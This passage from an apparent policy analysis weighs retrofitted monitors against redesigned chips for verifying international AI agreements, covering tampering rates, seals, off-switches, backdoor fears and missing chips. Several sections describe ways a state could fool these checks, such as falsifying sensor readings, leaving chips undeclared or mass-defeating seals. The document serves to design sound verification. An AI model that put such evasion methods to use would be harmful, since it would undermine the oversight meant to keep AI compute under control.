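| EU tachographs, February 2021 | 0.24% of trucks and buses | Police operation |
| Washington interlocks | 21% of drivers with a device | Apparently all drivers evaluated |
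| US diesel pickups | 15% of trucks | Estimate from investigations |
| Puerto Rico meters | About 10% of meters checked | Spot check, selection unclear |

None of these is a clean random sample, so they can't be used to predict how many AI verification devices a Prover would alter. The methods of tampering are more informative. Most cheats avoided the strongest part of the device. Truck drivers fed false input to an intact recorder, and interlock users could drive another car. In a data center, a Prover could similarly falsify the readings from a server slot, move a power sensor to an idle cable or leave some chips out of the declaration. A stronger enclosure around the verification device would not prevent any of these.

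Cross-checks are the best protection against false input. The EU needed a second source of motion data because a tachograph can give the same reading when a truck is stationary as when someone has tampered with its sensor's input. This supports Petrie and Aarne's advice to combine independent measurements of AI chips. Designers of such a system would have to expect measurements to disagree for innocent reasons, like the lost satellite signals in Italy, and decide beforehand how inspectors should handle these cases.

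Dishonest workshops, utility employees and a gaming inspector all had legitimate access to the devices, and a Prover's technicians would have similar access. An intelligence service might also recruit an inspector. The Dutch practice of surprise repeat checks would be fairly easy to copy. Shortly after one team had installed or checked the monitors on a rack, a separate team would check them again. The parties should also agree that inspectors can isolate a suspicious rack at once, so that the Prover can't remove evidence overnight.

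Of the Washington drivers who were supposed to have an interlock, 44 percent had none, while only about 12 percent had one and were found to have tampered with it. Similarly, if an agreement covers AI chips only after their owners declare them, undeclared chips may be a bigger problem than any weakness in the seals.

### Where the analogy fails

Data centers are far easier to monitor than trucks. The EU had about six million vehicles with tachographs in 2010, spread across hundreds of thousands of small companies, and its inspectors now check less than 5 percent of drivers' working days. Large AI data centers are few and stay in one place, and each would hold enough valuable hardware to justify the cost of keeping inspectors there permanently. Casual tampering of the kind that affects a few percent of trucks should be rare there.

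The EU's slow replacement of tachographs is also a poor guide to how quickly verification devices could be replaced. Trucks stay in use for many years, whereas O'Gara and colleagues assume that accelerators last about three years. Improved devices could arrive with each new generation of chips, though a flaw in devices already installed would still need to be fixed quickly.

Other differences favor the cheater. Fines and the loss of a license deter a transport company, but they mean little to a state that thinks its security is at stake. A state can also buy the same monitors and seals, practice on them for years and keep its methods secret. The EPA could find tampering by reading advertisements, and the FBI by looking for people who sold tampering services, but a state would not advertise its program.

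Decisions to tamper would also be less independent. If 1,000 transport companies each have a 3 percent chance of tampering, about 30 will do it, and inspectors will learn what to look for by catching the careless ones. If one government decides for all its data centers, there may be no tampering for years and then a great deal at once. Inspectors would have had no early cases to learn from, so several years of clean inspections would be weaker evidence than they appear.

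Identical hardware makes this worse, because a method that works on one server will probably work on all of them. A 10,000-GPU data center has 1,250 eight-GPU servers. If each had one ordinary seal, a practiced person taking the median 43 seconds per seal could defeat them all in about 15 hours, with about $110 in materials. Guards and cameras would make that much harder, so they would provide most of the protection.

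Good forgeries also weaken random inspection. If the Prover has opened 1 percent of its units, 300 random inspections have a 95 percent chance of finding one, provided that inspectors recognize every opened unit. If they recognize only one in ten, the chance drops to 26 percent, and they would need about 3,000 inspections to bring it back to 95 percent. Even that number assumes that missing one forgery doesn't make inspectors more likely to miss the next. If the Prover uses the same method everywhere, inspectors who miss it once will probably miss it every time.

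The parties could assign several seal designs to servers at random. A Prover that had learned to defeat one design out of five could then open only about 250 of the 1,250 servers, which would make it much harder to hide a training run that needs the whole building. It would not prevent the smaller violation in Gloria Z's example, in which a company hides a run on 100 GPUs, because that run needs only 13 servers and the company could pick ones with the design it can defeat.

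## Retrofit compared with redesigning the chip

Verification circuits built into the die would be harder to detach or deceive than any added device, but only chips that nobody has made yet could have them. The options compare as follows:

| Option | Time to coverage | Resistance to tampering | Fit with current servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and firmware | Months | Cheap physical attacks can defeat it | Good on the newest racks, weak on older chips |
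| Interlock in the network card | 2–4 years if integration is easy | Hard to feed false data, but needs an enclosure | Replaceable part, but misses NVLink |
| Module in a server slot | About a year | The host can falsify its readings | Fits spare drive bays |
| Sealed enclosure | 1–3 years if only tamper-evident | Good with inspections, but unproven on AI servers | Easier with liquid cooling than with fans |
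| Cap on links between chips | Months | Easy to inspect, but a state can undo it in days | Works with any chip, but slows some permitted work |
| Network taps | 1–2 years | Relies on guards more than on seals | Easy on front-end cables, hard inside racks |
| Power meters | Months | A false reference recording can blind them | Building meters need no change to servers |
| Redesigned die | 3.7–7.9 years | Strongest against physical attack, but hard to inspect | Needs new chips |

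The times for software, slot modules, link caps and power meters are rough guesses, based on how little new hardware these options need.

### How long the old chips would matter

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne estimated that redesigning the die and phasing out older chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. Designers would need 1 to 4 years to change all the leading accelerators, and the older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new ones went on sale. Petrie and Aarne thought a retrofit could be deployed in 2 to 4 years if it was easy to integrate with current hardware. Otherwise, it would also have to wait for the chip designers.

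The second period depends on how fast the world adds computing power. The research institute Epoch AI found that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, or doubled every 10 months. If every chip sold after a certain date has the new feature, the older chips' share of the total after t months is 1 / 2^(t/10). That share falls to 11 percent after 2.7 years and 4 percent after 3.9 years.

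NVIDIA's Volta generation made up 11 percent of the company's installed computing power 2.75 years after its successor, Ampere, first appeared in the sales data, and 4 percent a year later. But NVIDIA kept selling Volta chips after Ampere arrived, and their total computing power rose by about 40 percent. A redesigned chip would probably also share the market with the old design for a while.

Growth has been somewhat faster lately. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, doubling about every nine months. Epoch AI's January estimate of 3.3-fold a year, which covers all major chip designers since 2022, includes an exceptional surge in 2023.

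| Growth per year | Doubling time | Old chips' share after 2.7 years | After 3.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold (the 2025 estimate) | 10 months | 11% | 4% |
| 2.6-fold (the latest year) | 9 months | 8% | 2% |
| 3.3-fold (since 2022) | 7 months | 4% | 1% |
| 1.5-fold (a possible slowdown) | 21 months | 33% | 21% |

At the latest rate, the older chips' share would fall to 11 percent after 2.4 years and 4 percent after 3.4. The estimate for a redesign would then drop to between 3.4 and 7.4 years. However, one year looks too short to change a die, since the industry estimates are two to three years. With a two-year minimum, the range is 4.4 to 7.4 years. A redesign begun in December 2026 would then reach this level of coverage between spring 2031 and spring 2034.

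An agreement to limit AI could itself cause the slowdown in the last row. If states stopped building data centers, the old chips would keep their share and a redesign would cover very little. The states would then have to retrofit their existing chips or switch them off.

A small share of existing chips can also provide a lot of computing power. By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If 1 percent of that stock stayed in use outside the agreement, it could perform about 7 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, assuming each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ per second. That is about 700 times the threshold in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. Waiting for old chips to lose importance therefore makes sense if the aim is to control the largest models of the day,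 but not if the agreement sets a fixed limit.

The same growth helps retrofits. If computing power grew 2.6-fold a year and manufacturers fitted a module to every new server, the fitted servers would hold 62 percent of the world's AI computing power after one year and 85 percent after two. Technicians would have to visit only the older servers. That is still a large job. Ten million accelerators, at eight per server, fill 1.25 million servers, and 1,000 teams each fitting ten servers a day would need about four months. The 2 to 4 years for a retrofit may not include all of this work, so the comparison with a redesign may be slightly too favorable to retrofits.

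### The 2027 target

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. Companies planned to build huge data centers between 2025 and 2030, and AI development after 2030 may still depend on them. They therefore outlined a program for an outside organization, with a budget of $10 million to $100 million and four projects:

| Project | Person-years | Public progress by December 2026 |
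|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 | No complete test on a modern accelerator |
| Guarantee processor | 12–44 | Open security chips to build on, but no finished design |
| Accurate compute graph | About 24 | No working demonstration |
| Automatic checking of rules | 4 for basic rules, 10 or more for advanced ones | No checker for such graphs |

Work on the guarantee processor would start with 2 to 4 person-years of studying existing network cards, and the remaining effort would go into a new open design. Most of the work on the compute graph would go into developing a language for describing what each accelerator does and ways to check those descriptions. If this proved too difficult, Petrie and Aarne would keep the same processor and enclosure but use software that estimates the type of workload.

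The four projects total roughly 40 to 90 person-years. A team of 30 could do the work in one and a half to three years, and would then have to combine the parts and test the result on real workloads. At $300,000 per person-year, salaries would total $12 million to $27 million. The rest of the budget could pay for manufacturing test chips and hiring experts to attack them. Money should not be the main obstacle. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, and $100 million is about an hour of spending at that rate.

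Even if the program had started in April 2025 with full funding, it would have taken two to four years, finishing between spring 2027 and spring 2029. No such program appears to have started, so the full system will almost certainly miss the 2027 target. If work began now, it would finish between the end of 2028 and the end of 2030. Simpler devices, such as power meters and taps on front-end cables, could be in pilot use sooner.

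### Thousands of off-switches in one die

What a retrofit can't match is the position of circuits inside the die, where data moves fastest and an attacker has the least access.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for using this position to control a chip. A designer would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the die and give each one a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data. A block does its job only while it has a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on and falls with each operation. To get more, the block generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends this number to whoever authorizes the chip. The authorizer signs a license for that number, so the owner can't reuse an old license. The block checks the signature with a public key wired into its circuits and, if the signature is valid,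 adds to the allowance.

On a conventional chip, a voltage attack may need to defeat only one signature check at startup. On a chip with off-switches, the attacker would have to defeat most of the off-switch blocks without damaging the logic beside them. Even if each attempt had a 99.9 percent chance of success, the chance of defeating 5,000 blocks in a row would be less than 1 percent.

Some common ion-beam tools may be precise enough to edit the newest chips. TamperSec's recruiter considers them so, though Petrie argues that most are too coarse. The features on these chips are also larger than the names of manufacturing processes suggest. The wires on a "5-nanometer" chip, for example, are about 30 nanometers apart. A state could probably edit a single block, but editing thousands of blocks on each of thousands of chips looks impractical.

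Petrie estimates that a block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. At that size, 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that such a small block could also protect against voltage attacks and information leaks through power draw. But even if each block were ten times larger, 1,000 blocks would use the same 0.5 percent, and an attacker would still have a lot of work to do.

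Using many blocks doesn't protect against a flaw they all share. Petrie would therefore mix several designs on one chip, including one that needs no cryptography. In that design, the authorizer and the block share 10,000 secret bits, and each license must contain 50 of them, which the block picks at random. After 100 licenses, an observer would know at most half of the bits. Forging the next license would then mean guessing about 25 unknown bits, which would take about 2²⁵ attempts, or roughly a year at one per second.

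The signing keys are another shared weakness. Anyone who stole them could unlock every chip, and if someone destroyed all the copies, no chip could ever get another license. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several countries, using separate keys for each batch of chips and requiring several parties to sign together. The authorizer would also have to sign licenses quickly. In Petrie's example, a million chips have 1,000 blocks each and every block needs two licenses a day, which requires 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 per second.

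The off-switches would give a Verifier little evidence about what a chip is computing. They stop chips that have no license, but a licensed chip can train any model its allowance covers. A Verifier could check a ban on training only if the designer also put a guarantee processor on the die.

### Suspicion of the chip's maker

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain what it called backdoor risks in the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market. The regulator worried that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, as Fortune (2025) reported. NVIDIA replied that its chips contain no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

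In its notice, the regulator mentioned American lawmakers who wanted location tracking in exported chips, apparently referring to the Chip Security Act, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025). The regulator also cited American AI experts who had supposedly revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. The story spread quickly on Chinese social media, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

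China may also have had commercial reasons to discourage purchases of American chips. Still, a bill that had not passed was enough to raise the subject. China would probably not accept real off-switches in an American die unless it had a say over the licenses and could confirm that the circuits did nothing else.

Confirming that a redesigned chip matches its published design would be very difficult. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges of features built into the chip. It also lists how to check a scan of a chip against its published design as an open research problem. Inspectors can't examine every chip, because a full examination destroys the chip.

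Aarne and Petrie suggest examining a random sample, for example one device in 1,000. If 1,000 devices in a production run contained a backdoor, the chance of picking at least one would be 63 percent. If only 100 did, the chance would be 10 percent. A larger sample would raise these chances, but sampling accelerators is expensive. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at about $25,000, so taking apart one in 1,000 from a run of a million would destroy $25 million worth of chips.

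A separate module makes destructive inspection much cheaper. If each module cost $500, inspectors could destroy 3 percent of a million modules for $15 million, plus the cost of the examination. They would then have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 100 altered modules, assuming they recognize a backdoor when they examine one. Modules could also be made with older manufacturing processes, which produce larger features that are easier to scan.

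The two sides could also supervise production together. Aarne and Petrie suggest locking the factory's machines to the agreed design and sending the finished processors to randomly chosen test sites. They also suggest giving each customer a random mix of devices, so that a saboteur who altered one batch could not predict who would receive it. States might manage this for one production line of simple processors, but NVIDIA and its manufacturers would probably resist it for their most advanced chips.

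Two rival blocs could design the enclosures for each other's chips, since each would have a strong reason to make an enclosure that the other couldn't open. Aarne and Petrie would not have the blocs design each other's guarantee processors, because a hidden flaw in the processor's licensing system could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

A trusted module does not make the accelerator trustworthy, so China could still suspect a backdoor in the H20 itself. But the module would not give the chip's maker any new control over the chip.

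### Chips that disappear before anyone fits a module

A retrofitted accelerator leaves the factory as a working chip and gets its module later. A Prover could take some chips before the module is added and build a secret data center with them. If a factory made a million accelerators and its records were off by 0.5 percent, 5,000 could be missing, more than twice the 2,048 that DeepSeek used to train V3.

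Verification circuits on the die largely remove this problem. Petrie and Aarne point out that the same mask (the template that prints the circuits) produces both the accelerator and its guarantee processor, so every chip made from that mask has both. Leaving the processor out would require a second set of masks and the chip factory's help. Off-switches go further, because a stolen chip powers on with no allowance and can't do anything without a license.

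For retrofits, the best precaution is to fit the module as early as possible, ideally at the plant that assembles the circuit boards. Inspectors could then compare the number of dies the chip factory produced with the number of boards fitted with the module. They would also have to count failed chips, because the factory could report working chips as defective. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction and shipping the others in tamper-evident packaging.

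None of this helps with accelerators companies have already sold. For those, Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on the chipmakers' records, and then owners would hand over some of the chips for retrofitting. They expect good coverage because a few large companies own most of the chips, but they concede it would be hard to prove that no government has a secret data center. A redesign has the same gap, since the old chips would keep working without an off-switch.

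### Who has to cooperate

Redesigning a chip requires the cooperation of its designer and the factory that makes it. NVIDIA's chips account for just over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and Google's and Amazon's make up much of the rest. Each company would have to change its own designs, and so would Huawei, which Epoch AI estimates sold about 100,000 Ascend 910B accelerators in the first quarter of 2024. Export controls limit which American chips China can buy, so it might welcome a verification device that works with both NVIDIA's and Huawei's chips.

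Retrofits move most of the work to the data center's owner. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a single US law could require retrofits for most of it. The other 29 percent belongs to many more owners, and a treaty would depend on the governments with jurisdiction over them.

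Some retrofits need more help from the chipmaker than others. A power meter or a tap on the front-end cable needs only the owner's permission. A slot module may need NVIDIA to allow memory reads in confidential mode, and new firmware needs NVIDIA's signature. Petrie and Aarne expect network cards to require more collaboration than management controllers. The retrofits that need the least help also tend to give the weakest evidence. Baker and colleagues similarly note that the strongest network taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chip, which would require the manufacturer's help.

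### The 2026 feasibility ratings

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware measures on a four-step scale:

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | On-site inspections, coarse power monitoring |
| Near-term | External limits on cluster size, location checks by software |
| Requires R&D | FlexHEG, counting operations on the chip, off-switches |
| Speculative | Limits on links built into the chip, training runs that need several governments' signatures |

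"Requires R&D" means that a measure is technically plausible but has no working prototype. FlexHEG and off-switches have the same rating, so an ambitious retrofit is not clearly closer to working than a redesign, though people could install the retrofit sooner once it worked. The ratings are little help in choosing between the two because Ansari rates flexHEG as one measure, whether it is a replaceable network card or a processor on the die. Some of the evidence is also newer than the ratings, including Kimpson's test of a power monitor in November.

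Ansari relies on a slower schedule for changes to the chip than Petrie and Aarne's. That schedule allows 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for the chips to spread, or 5.5 to 8 years in total. The upper ends nearly match, but Aarne co-wrote both estimates, so the match is not independent confirmation. The lower ends differ more, and 5.5 years seems more realistic than Petrie and Aarne's 3.7 for a change that several rival companies would have to make.

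Ansari thinks even a state could not afford to edit thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about someone adding a backdoor during design or manufacturing. This favors separate modules, because it makes inspection at least as important as physical strength. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, think built-in features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but expect that Provers could get around both built-in and added devices until research has advanced substantially.

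Ansari adds that governments may have limited time to impose a new design. They could do it today by pressuring the very few companies that can manufacture leading AI chips, but that leverage will shrink if more countries learn to make such chips during the five to eight years a redesign takes. Retrofits depend less on this leverage, because inspectors can attach a meter or a tap to an accelerator from any manufacturer. Work on retrofits would still be useful if a redesign followed, since Petrie and Aarne expect that engineers could later move circuits and code developed for a network card onto the die.
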